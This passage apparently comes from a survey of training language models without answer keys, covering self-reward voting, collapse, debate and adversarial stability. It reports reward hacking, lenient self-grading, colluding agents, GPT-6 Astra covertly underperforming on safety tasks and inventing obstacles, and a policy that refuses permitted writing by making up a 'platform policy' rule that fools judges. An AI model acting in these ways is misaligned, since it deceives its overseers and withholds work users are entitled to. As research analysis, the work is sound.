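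Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models collapsed at steps ranging from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. He et al. present the test as an efficient way to choose a base model without correct answers. The training run doesn't need correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy, as they define it, requires them.

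### Wrong votes and shared errors

In an experiment by He and colleagues, every training run had 600 steps and only the number of problems varied. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The researchers also picked 32 problems on which the vote was nearly always wrong. Training on these still improved the model's results on contest problems, an improvement that sharpening each problem separately can't explain.

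Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *WRONG VOTES, RIGHT GRADIENTS*, argue for looking at the whole batch. Each update sums the changes computed from hundreds of problems and applies the total to one set of parameters. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the changes from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while those from right votes share a direction and accumulate.

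To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. They compared each reward's expected update with the update from correct answers, using a cosine that equals 1 when the two point the same way. For majority voting, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. Errors that followed a pattern changed the update much more than the same number of random errors. When 20% of the correct rewards were flipped at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when the same share was flipped by a common rule, which targeted the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was negative, so training would have made the model worse.

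This means voting can exceed the ceiling in the 100-problem example. Wilson and colleagues cite a TTRL result in which a model's majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% correct. In their own run, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in that set. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would produce.

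Training with the answer key still worked better than training with voting. After 20 steps, the chance that a single response was right rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with the key. But the share of problems where the majority answer was right rose by only 2.6 points with voting, against 9.9 with the key, so most of the gain from voting looks like sharpening. The training runs were also short, used one model and ended before the point where He and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

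Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of the fall. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others move every answer the same way, such as a bias towards a particular number. With $N$ problems, a parameter that belongs to one of them receives $1/N$ of the training signal, and a shared parameter receives all of it. While the model is still undecided on many problems, a small shared bias grows, because it tips close votes and the tipped votes then reinforce it. More problems mean that each one takes longer to settle, which gives the bias more time. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at about

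$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^{2}\,G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the initial size of the bias, $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less confident. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and a model 62% sure of each answer, simulations put the threshold at 536 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts it to roughly a quarter.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. A version designed so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed. Adding such a parameter back made the collapse return. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from a tiny network with two possible answers. Forecasts made from the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

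Wilson's and Ding's accounts are fairly consistent, since shared errors are the dangerous ones in both. Wilson and colleagues found a slight shared component in the errors of successive steps. It was far smaller than the shared component of the correct signal, but it made errors accumulate a little faster than random ones would. Longer runs could show whether it grows into the kind of bias Ding describes.

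Success also depends on the model's earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models improved on mathematics and science even when the reward came from their own outputs. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in its training text. The models that failed often reached right answers through steps that didn't support them. A Llama model that had failed began to improve after further training on mathematical text and on examples with explicit reasoning.

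The table from Yang and colleagues shows that Llama models can gain from voting, so the divide isn't absolute. But if self-reward works mainly in models that learned sound reasoning from earlier data, then some of the outside judgment has only moved to an earlier stage of training.

### Adding a verifier, a second model or a few answers

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that alternates between generating solutions and verifying them. The most common answer to each problem wins a vote, and the verifier then examines solutions that reached it. If the verifier rejects most of them, the problem drops out of that round of training. The verifier is also trained on the votes, learning to accept the most common answer and reject the rarest.

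On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80% during training under ordinary voting but stayed above 90% with the verifier. The share of correct votes among the problems the verifier kept rose from 75% to 88%. Across three models, final accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with TTRL. Some of that gain came from letting the model revise solutions it had rejected. On first attempts alone, the lead was 2.7 to 3.8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct verdicts on MATH-500 solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

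The verifier can correct the same votes it learns from if it learns to spot signs of bad reasoning on problems where the vote is right and then recognizes them where the vote is wrong. This requires the votes to be right often enough and their errors to be varied. A reasoning error that the model repeats on every problem would pass both the vote and the verifier.

In *Co-RL*, the vote comes from another model. Two models with separate parameters answer the same problems, and each earns reward for matching the other's majority answer. In a simplified version with equal learning rates, Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if their initial probabilities of being right, $p_A$ and $p_B$, satisfy

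$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore lead one that is right 20% of the time to the right answer, whereas the second model voting alone would move towards its wrong answer. The theorem also implies that if the models are right 60% and 30% of the time, both end up wrong, although the first would have reached the right answer by itself. Exchanging votes helps only when the stronger signal tends to be the right one.

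The best version pairs a Qwen model with a Llama model and gives one of them reworded problems. Its averages for the four models in the earlier table were 49.3, 43.9, 58.3 and 47.7, slightly above the scores from training on correct answers. It beat TTRL by only two points on average. In longer runs, TTRL collapsed but the paired models did not, which left a gap of about 22 points on MATH-500. Across the experiments, pairs that disagreed more gained more. In mixed pairs, exactly one model was right on 29% to 31% of problems before training, compared with 19% to 25% in pairs from one family.

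Each model serves as an external rater for the other. The pair had no outside help except the rewording, which a third model supplied. So this is evidence that two different models can learn from each other without an answer key, which is a weaker result than one model learning from its own copies.

Rentschler and Roberts added a little outside information by showing the grader the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems before asking whether the solutions were correct. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run that had collapsed without them. With answers to 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, accuracy fell only slightly.

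The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few known answers are enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the grader's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. On a problem where the grader can tell that the answer is wrong, that probability might drop from 0.99 to 0.01, which lowers the reward by 4.6. If one of 100 problems has a known answer, using the phrase instead of solving the problems gains about 9.4 in total and loses 4.6. If ten have known answers, it gains 8.6 and loses 46. These probabilities are invented, and the real effect also depends on how far behaviour learned on one problem spreads to others. But they show how large losses on a few problems with known answers can outweigh small gains on many others.

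### What the failures imply for opposition

All these rewards favour agreement, whether with the model's other samples, its own verdict, the result of a cooperative debate or a partner. The sharpening theory was built for voting and confidence rewards and doesn't cover a game in which one copy of the model is rewarded for refuting another. The collapse of majority voting therefore doesn't prove that adversarial training would collapse, and the early gains from voting aren't evidence that an opponent can replace a judge.

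Systems that set copies of a model against each other have mostly kept a separate way of scoring answers. In R-Zero, a self-play method that He and colleagues classify with the voting methods, the proposer gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% sure. This competition affects which problems the solver is given, but the solver is still rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers, so training can reinforce its mistakes.

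A direct test would train an answerer, an opposing critic and a judge as copies of one changing model, without any known answers. None of the experiments above does this. The self-grading results suggest that the judge would be the weakest part, since one that accepts empty assurances from an answerer might also accept empty accusations from a critic. A critic could expose some of those assurances, as DeepMind's critic apparently did when the policy stopped impersonating a frozen judge. But if the judge changes along with the answerer and critic, nothing would correct an error that all three share, even if the answerer and critic avoided cycling through strategies.

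## How is adversarial training kept stable?

A policy trained against a frozen scorer has a fixed target. When two policies train against each other, every update to one changes what the other should do, so training can go wrong even with a reliable judge. The players may keep cycling through the same strategies, or one may win so often that neither learns anything. They may also stop opposing each other, and the scores may look good while the answers get worse.

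### Chasing each other in circles

In a very small game, one player controls a number $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be low, while the other controls $y$ and wants it to be high. If both numbers are zero, neither player can gain by changing its own number alone, because the product stays at zero. This is the game's equilibrium. Now let both players start at 1 and repeatedly take a small step in whichever direction currently helps them:

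$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1\,x$$

The first step takes them to 0.9 and 1.1. The squared distance from equilibrium was 2 and is now $0.81+1.21=2.02$. The same thing happens at every step, because

$$(x-0.1y)^2+(y+0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

The distance itself therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5% per step. After 63 steps, the players have gone once around the equilibrium and are 37% further from it than when they started. This happens because each step is the right reply to the opponent's last position, but the opponent moves at the same time.

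Averaging helps because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel. The average of the first 63 positions is only 0.08 from equilibrium, although the players are 1.93 away by then. But the steps have to shrink over time, or the spiral grows too fast for the positions to cancel. Over 1,000 steps of the same size, the average is about 2.0 from equilibrium. A language model is also harder to average than a number, because averaging the parameters of two copies doesn't average their behaviour. To average behaviour, developers can keep many old copies and pick one at random for each prompt.

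The players can also take turns. If $y$ responds to the new $x$ instead of the old one, the quantity $x^2+y^2-0.1xy$ never changes. The players then circle the equilibrium forever at a distance between 1.35 and 1.41, so they stop moving outward but don't converge. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) alternates between training a proposer and a solver, but the two share one set of weights, so training either role also changes the other. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) alternates between training a verifier and the models that rewrite solutions for it, and restarts each from its base model every round. A restart discards tricks that worked only on an old opponent, along with any skill the model had gained.

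A pull towards a reference policy does bring the circling to an end. Suppose each player also pays a penalty for leaving its starting value of 1:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\left[y + 0.1(x-1)\right], \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1\left[x - 0.1(y-1)\right]$$

The circles now shrink by about 0.5% a step, and the players settle at $x=-0.09$ and $y=0.11$, which is 0.14 from equilibrium. The penalty causes this remaining error, but if the designer makes that point the new reference and repeats the procedure, each round cuts the distance to about a tenth of its previous value. The penalty weight here is 0.1. Below about 0.05, the pull is too weak and the players still spiral outwards. The Kullback–Leibler penalty in ordinary training can stabilize the players in the same way, but a weight that suits a single policy may be too small for two.

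Training against a pool of past opponents helps prevent forgetting. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that trains only against an opponent's latest habit learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. If it plays against saved copies that cover all three moves, no single move beats the pool. Forgetting could also happen in debate if a critic switched from attacking arithmetic to attacking missing cases and the answerer forgot how to defend its arithmetic. Pools take computing time, and they contain only strategies that earlier copies found.

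It is unclear to what extent debate training needs these stabilizing methods. Kenton and colleagues trained both roles from the current policy, without an opponent pool, and found no clear cycle in cross-play.

### When one side always wins

Group comparison provides no training signal when every sampled answer gets the same reward, so neither player learns if the critic wins every debate. With win-or-lose rewards and eight samples per group, fewer than 1% of groups have identical rewards when the sides are evenly matched. That share rises to 43% when one side wins 90% of the time, and to 92% when it wins 99% of the time.

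Averaging several votes from the judge keeps some variety in the rewards, but it can mislead training. The original form of GRPO takes the difference between each solution's reward and the group average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose seven solutions get no votes and the eighth gets one vote out of eight by accident. GRPO then reinforces the eighth solution exactly as much as if it had won all eight votes.

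*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods for training single policies that avoid wasting computation on uniform groups. DAPO samples extra prompts and discards groups that would produce no update, GRESO predicts which prompts will produce such groups and skips them, and PODS trains on a subset of samples whose rewards differ most. None of these methods can create differences in reward when the critic wins every debate.

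The designer also has to compare each output only with others in the same role. Suppose the critic wins 90% of the votes on average and the answerer 10%. A critique that wins 80% is below the critic's average and should become less likely. If the designer subtracted a shared average of 50% from every score, training would reinforce that critique and discourage a solution that won 20%, twice the answerer's average. SPIRAL avoids this by keeping a separate average for each role.

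Designers also handicap the stronger side, because separate averages don't make a lopsided game fair. DeepMind's word limits on the critic are one example. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) offers a less obvious one, in which one copy of a model writes prompts to draw out harmful answers and another copy has to respond safely. If every prompt were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker therefore disguises both harmful requests, such as one for a program that deletes public government files, and harmless ones, such as one for a program that reads them.

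Another approach is to train only the side that is behind. In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter banking support agent against a 7-billion-parameter adversarial customer, which tries to phrase requests so that the agent calls the wrong tool. After each match, the weaker side trains on its recent transcripts, 70% failures and 30% successes, while its opponent stays frozen. The successes are included to keep it from forgetting what already worked. The smaller agent won more than half of the contests throughout, so size alone doesn't show which side will be stronger. In TraceForge, however, the critic was useful only if it was at least as large as the generator.

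### Opponents that stop opposing

Two copies of a model with the same parameters might cooperate more easily than they compete. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for rejecting adversarial feedback. It argues that self-training needs a selection signal from outside the model, and that an adversarial or checking model is no substitute because such pairs tend to reward hack "via tacit cooperation".

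The argument is one sentence long and is supported only by a citation of *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025). That paper proposes training a model on its success at taking over disk space. Three agents explore, plan and write code together, and an automatic check measures the space gained. The paper contains no adversarial pair and doesn't discuss tacit cooperation.

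The 2026 experiment has no opponents either, so it doesn't test whether training between two players is stable. Dodgson and colleagues repeatedly retrained three lines of a Qwen model on the models' own successful attempts to free disk space. Over 13 versions, the best line went from freeing 2.5% of the available space to 16.9%. Another line, which trained on its three best earlier datasets, rose to 13.9% and then fell back to 4.5%. The experiment shows that a model can learn from a physical outcome, but that an outside signal doesn't guarantee stability.

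Whether a critic and its opponent benefit from cooperating depends on how they are rewarded. In debate, their rewards always add up to 1, so cooperating can't increase their total. A critic that is lenient on a solution loses reward to its opponent, and training makes its lenient critiques less likely.

Training can also go wrong when one role's reward favours easy outputs from the other. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to judge pairs of them, and describes a failure called the "Empty Solution Loop". If the judge can earn reward on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the writer may drift towards empty programs, which are easy to reject. The writer's reward comes from test cases and is zero for an empty program, so the drift must come from the two roles sharing one model. Training the judge only on pairs with a correct program would remove the incentive, but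 identifying those pairs again requires the test cases.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model uses the same parameters to write a response and to judge it against a list of requirements, such as using exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. Both roles also share a reward, the fraction of requirements that the model judges to be met. The model can raise this reward by writing better responses or by judging more leniently, and without safeguards it became more lenient. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program can score, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward rose.

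Dash and colleagues prevent this collapse by also training the judge on labelled examples and replayed ones, and by penalizing a general rise in approvals. The labels restore an outside check. The collapse is good evidence against letting a model grade itself for a shared reward, but much weaker evidence against debate, where the players' rewards conflict and the judge is frozen.

Models may also bring cooperative habits to adversarial training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports games between copies of a model, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The larger models cooperated almost every time when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, whatever the payoffs. Renaming the moves Circle and Square broke the pattern in all four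 models. The habit evidently came from the names, so a critic's instructions may matter more than its rewards before training begins.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool a judge. But they argue that debate training starts from models that don't yet collude, and that it can try to rule out each small move toward collusion. Developers who want to use debate to catch bad behaviour in a finished model should therefore train it with debate first.

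The starting point matters because training rewards each critique relative to the others in its group. Suppose a critic goes easy on the answerer in 99 attempts out of 100. A group of eight critiques then contains at least one serious attack about 8% of the time, and training reinforces that attack. If the critic goes easy in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000, the figure drops to 0.08%. If it always goes easy, all eight critiques get much the same reward, and there is no serious attack to reinforce. Training can therefore keep a critic honest, but may be unable to make it honest again once it has stopped attacking seriously.

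*PROVE* (2026) casts some doubt on the assumption that models don't collude at the start. Its agents worked through ten episodes in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Before any training against collusion, they colluded in 65% of episodes, and one agent had typically given in before the collusion began. Reinforcement learning from verified evidence cut the rate to 1%, while task success stayed at around 87%. A critic in a single debate has no memory of earlier rounds, so it can't come to collude in this way, but letting debaters keep notes between debates would make this possible again.

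### Effort that a player holds back

A player can also fail to try when it has no partner. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes this behaviour in its model GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like research on making models more capable. In most of the sessions where researchers had noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

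According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the paired tasks used the same code with different names, comments and documentation. Excluding every open refusal still left a gap of 5 percentage points, while excluding every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75 points. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training rated quiet withholding higher than both an open refusal and a complete job, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

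OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically withholding effort, and the model had no second player to collude with. The study still matters for debate because a critic that has stopped looking for errors can write the same critique as an honest critic that found none. Comparing that critique with the others in its group will expose the problem only if some of the others came from a more careful search.

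A developer could test for this by planting known errors in correct solutions and counting how many the critic finds, or by giving the same solutions to a critic from a different model family. Both tests use outside information, but a small sample might be enough, just as a few known answers were enough to keep self-grading stable.

### Warning signs that need no answer key

Answers can get worse while every number in the training log looks good. The Model Collapse Step detects this kind of failure but needs correct answers to calculate. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities and the written criteria it is supposed to satisfy, called a rubric. They let the policy write responses while it can read the rubric, then compare how likely it finds each response with and without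 the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{average}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\right]$$

Here $o$ is a response, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is its average log-probability per token with the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same quantity without it. If the typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is $\ln(0.40/0.50)$, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap shrinks to −0.08. The policy then writes more as it would if it were given the rubric. If the policy instead starts learning the quirks of its grader, the gap should stop shrinking.

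The researchers trained Qwen models on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong model grading the responses. A panel of three leading models provided the reference scores. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. The training reward kept rising, so it could not show when to stop. The self-gap and the panel's scores both peaked in the middle of training. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 across the four main runs.

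Two curves that both rise for most of a run can easily correlate highly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. This makes the gap a useful but imprecise guide to when to stop training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, so stopping at the gap's peak could have been up to four checkpoints too early or too late. Each setting also had only one training run.

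The self-gap measure can't detect a bad rubric. With the strong grader, judges who used the medical rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while the same models judging without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate and much less concise, yet the self-gap kept improving until the end of that run. The policy also interprets the rubric itself, so the gap could close even if the policy misunderstands the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the measure on single policies, without an opponent. A debate would need another written standard in place of the rubric, such as the judge's instructions.

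Win rates are easier to collect in a two-player game. In *RL-ADA*, training stops when the support agent has won at least 60% of contests in two matches in a row and its latest win rate differs from the previous one by no more than 5 points. Fixed rules and a frozen 7-billion-parameter judge decide the contests. The rule ended training after five matches:

| Match | Side that trained just before | Support agent's win rate |
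|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0.59 |
| 2 | Support agent | 0.68 |
| 3 | Customer | 0.56 |
| 4 | Support agent | 0.64 |
| 5 | Customer | 0.62 |

Narayanan and colleagues treat a stable win rate as a practical substitute for exploitability, which measures how much each player could gain by training fully against a frozen opponent. Their final match tested only the customer's side, where more training gained just 2 points. The support agent had not yet trained against this new customer. It had gained 9 and 8 points in its two earlier rounds of training, so it may well have improved further.

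The threshold is also smaller than the noise, which the researchers put at about 8 points per match. They advise against reading much into differences below 10. If 8 points is the spread of single runs, averages of two runs would show a real change of 10 points as 5 or less about one time in four.

On 12 held-out conversations, the support agent's tool choices improved from 75% correct before the matches to 100% after, and its rate of complete success doubled to 50%. But its rate of outright failure stayed at 33%. It now made procedural and conversational mistakes instead of choosing the wrong tool, and these could not be predicted from its stable win rate against one customer.

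How much the customer improved is also uncertain. The researchers report that it learned to hide its intent in realistic detail while naming the right general subject. The number of openings that stated the intent directly rose from 25 to 34 between the first two matches, out of roughly 50 in each. Learning can't explain that increase, because both matches used the same version of the customer.

Even a precisely measured win rate can stay level while the players cycle through the same strategies. In the $xy$ game with alternating turns, the product repeats about every 31 steps, so someone who checked it at that interval would see almost no change, although neither player was getting closer to equilibrium. Matches against several earlier opponents would help to reveal such a cycle, and Buhl and colleagues' test with a frozen opponent would show whether either side could still easily improve.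 But the players can pass both tests with a false answer if the judge prefers it.

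## Can an opponent replace people where the question is what people want?

Nearly all the training experiments so far used tasks that already had a correct answer, so researchers could check how often a judge had been fooled. Many requests have no such answer. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died of a heart attack last week. He had complained of chest pain on Saturday, and she had told him to wait until Monday to see his doctor. She asks whether he would have lived if she had taken him to hospital.

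One reply tells her that nothing would have changed the outcome and promises that the guilt will fade within weeks. Another opens with survival rates for early treatment, says he would probably have had a better chance, and adds that people often misread chest pain.

An opposing critic can improve both replies by objecting that nobody knows whether the outcome would have been the same, that the promise about guilt may well prove false, and that opening with survival rates is cold. After revision, the first reply says that she acted out of care and on the basis of what she knew, and it leaves out the odds. The second says gently that earlier treatment might have helped and that she had no way of knowing. Neither reply now contains an error, but the first is more comforting and the second is more candid.

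Let $c$ be how comforting a reply is, $h$ how candid it is, and $w$ the weight that a judge gives to comfort:

$$S = w\,c + (1-w)\,h$$

Suppose the first reply has $c=0.9$ and $h=0.4$, and the second has $c=0.5$ and $h=0.9$. A judge with $w=0.7$ scores them 0.75 and 0.62, while a judge with $w=0.4$ scores them 0.60 and 0.74. The preference switches at a $w$ of about 0.56. Even if debate worked perfectly with either judge, with no bluffing or flattery, training with one could produce a different chatbot from training with the other.

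The critic's objections changed $c$ and $h$, which depend largely on the wording of the replies. The critic can also argue about $w$, by pointing out that the woman asked a direct question, which is a reason for candour, or that she is alone at night, which is a reason for comfort. A judge might have overlooked either point, but the judge still has to decide how much each one counts.

### Preferences as facts about people

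One position is that preferences are facts about people, so the evidence for them has to come from people. On this view, an opponent can raise relevant considerations but can't set the standard for judging responses. For example, if two copies of a model both assume that grieving people want comfort above all, they can debate wording indefinitely without the debate revealing that a particular grieving woman wanted the truth.

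Asking a user what she wants would settle how the chatbot should answer her, but not how it should answer people who don't say what they want. Some of them will want comfort and others candour, so the developer has to decide whether to follow the majority, protect those whom a wrong guess would hurt most, or have the chatbot ask first. A complete survey of preferences would inform that choice, but somebody would still have to make it.

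The lack of an answer key also makes debate harder to test. If a critic persuades a judge that comfort matters more than candour, the judge may have understood the situation better or been manipulated, and its verdict would be the same either way. Researchers could compare the verdict with what people decide after thinking it over, but those people would be external raters.

A second position is that the model has already learned a great deal about what people want. Its training text includes condolence letters, advice columns and complaints about tactless doctors. It may predict a stranger's reactions better than a single hired rater could, and an opponent might draw out knowledge that the model didn't use in its first answer.

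There is good evidence that models have such knowledge. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on pairs of replies that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best models picked the preferred reply well over 90% of the time on the original 221 pairs. The researchers then added 217 harder pairs, and on the combined set the trend with model size suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Letting the models reason before choosing improved the larger ones considerably.

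The evidence that criticism draws this knowledge out is weaker. Bai and colleagues had models revise harmful replies, either directly or after writing a critique. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made almost no difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally better than the original replies, so it could apparently identify what to change without a sound argument for changing it. The models weren't rewarded for finding faults, so the experiment doesn't show what a trained opponent would add.

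Even a model that could predict everyone's preferences would leave the developer with the same choice as a complete survey.

### From ratings to written principles

Constitutional AI is the best-known attempt to reduce the number of human ratings in this area. In its first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticizes its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. The researchers train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chooses the better answer in each pair according to a principle, and the researchers train a reward model on those choices, as in other forms of RLAIF.

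The researchers wrote 16 principles for each stage. Under one, the better reply is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. For each of 182,831 comparisons, the program drew one principle at random, so each principle set the standard for about 11,400 labels. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm.

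People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, because the method replaced only the ratings of harm. They also wrote the worked examples that showed the model how to criticize and compare. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

The result of an evaluation depends on the standard raters are told to apply. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers chose the more harmless reply, which often rewarded a model for refusing to discuss a sensitive subject. For the 2022 tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The harmlessness gap between a model trained only for helpfulness and one also trained for harmlessness became much smaller. The researchers attribute this mainly to the new instruction, though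 they had also changed the company that supplied most of the workers. An opponent trained under the old instruction would have become better at defending evasive replies.

Training too hard on written principles can also cause problems. Some overtrained models gave harsh replies, and others added stock reassurance to most answers, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The woman asking about her father might find that worse than no reply. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but someone first had to read the replies and notice the problem.

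### Self-critique in released models

Some companies have since disclosed that their models help score their own answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, writes several responses to a task without a checkable answer and compares them in pairs. Moonshot's website for its Kimi chatbot gives writing a research report as an example of such a task.

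K2 makes these comparisons using three sets of written criteria. One expresses the values the company wants its assistant to have, another aims to prevent reward hacking, and the third, written by the company's data team, covers particular kinds of request. Before reinforcement learning began, the developers had also used a mixture of public and private preference data to train K2 as a judge. Human preferences therefore entered through both the data and the criteria.

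During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating K2's judgment with results from tasks that a program could check. They argue that this grounds its subjective judgments in objective ones. That is plausible for some qualities, since a judge that learns to catch unsupported steps in mathematics might also catch an unsupported promise to a grieving user. But mathematics results don't show how much comfort that user wants. The developers claim broad improvements but report no comparison between a critic that received these updates and one that didn't. The method also has no opponent, because K2 ranks its own responses and no copy of it is rewarded for attacking them.

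DeepSeek V4 seems to use a similar approach, according to Kili Technology, which sells data labelling. Kili says that a reward model that writes out its evaluations has reduced the need for human annotation on hard-to-verify tasks, but that the system still needs evaluation data guided by written criteria.

### People as designers and auditors

Under DeepMind's proposal, people write the rules of debate and audit the results while an AI judge handles individual answers, so the standard still comes from people. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are concerned less with using debate to teach values than with errors in supervision, which reward bad habits that might then spread. For example, a coding agent that gets away with altering its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

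For the grieving user, the judge might follow a rule to reject any promise the chatbot can't keep and to require an honest answer if the user has directly asked for one. The second half of that rule has much the same effect as choosing $w$. Auditors would then read a sample of replies and change the rule if the results seemed wrong to them.

Whether an auditor catches a bad habit depends on how common it is. If it appears in 1% of replies, an auditor who reads 100 replies at random misses it 37% of the time. Reading 300 cuts this to about 5%. An opponent could improve the odds by choosing which replies to show the auditor. It could also search for conversations in which two rules conflict, so that people can decide which rule should take priority.

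However, auditors bring their own preferences. Employees of an AI company may disagree with users about what makes a reply kind, so the developer would also need to hear from users. An AI judge might not react to an argument as users would either, since people and AI judges responded quite differently to the same debates in tests by Carro and colleagues.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton have not yet tested debate on tasks like this. They suggest training with small models and using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the correct answer. A March 2026 study shows how badly that substitute can fail without an opponent.

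### A strong judge that approved of refusals

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality. It scored responses to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies to earn high scores from the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses.

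Policies trained with non-reasoning judges soon earned nearly perfect rewards in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This is ordinary reward hacking, and larger judges only delayed it. The best reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, because the scores gpt-oss-120b gave their policies kept rising, most sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

The researchers then read responses from the most successful policy, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, the model refused, claiming that "platform policy" prohibited writing text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. gpt-oss-120b accepted the made-up rule and gave the refusal a 9. The model used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 examples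 the researchers inspected.

The trick also worked on a different judge. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The small Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to include warnings about this pattern, without success. Both judges date from 2025, and the trick might not work on newer ones, but a policy trained against a newer judge could learn a different trick.

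Checking the small judges on ordinary responses did not reveal the problem beforehand. The table shows their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Reward hacking lowered them |
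| Qwen3-8B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking lowered them |
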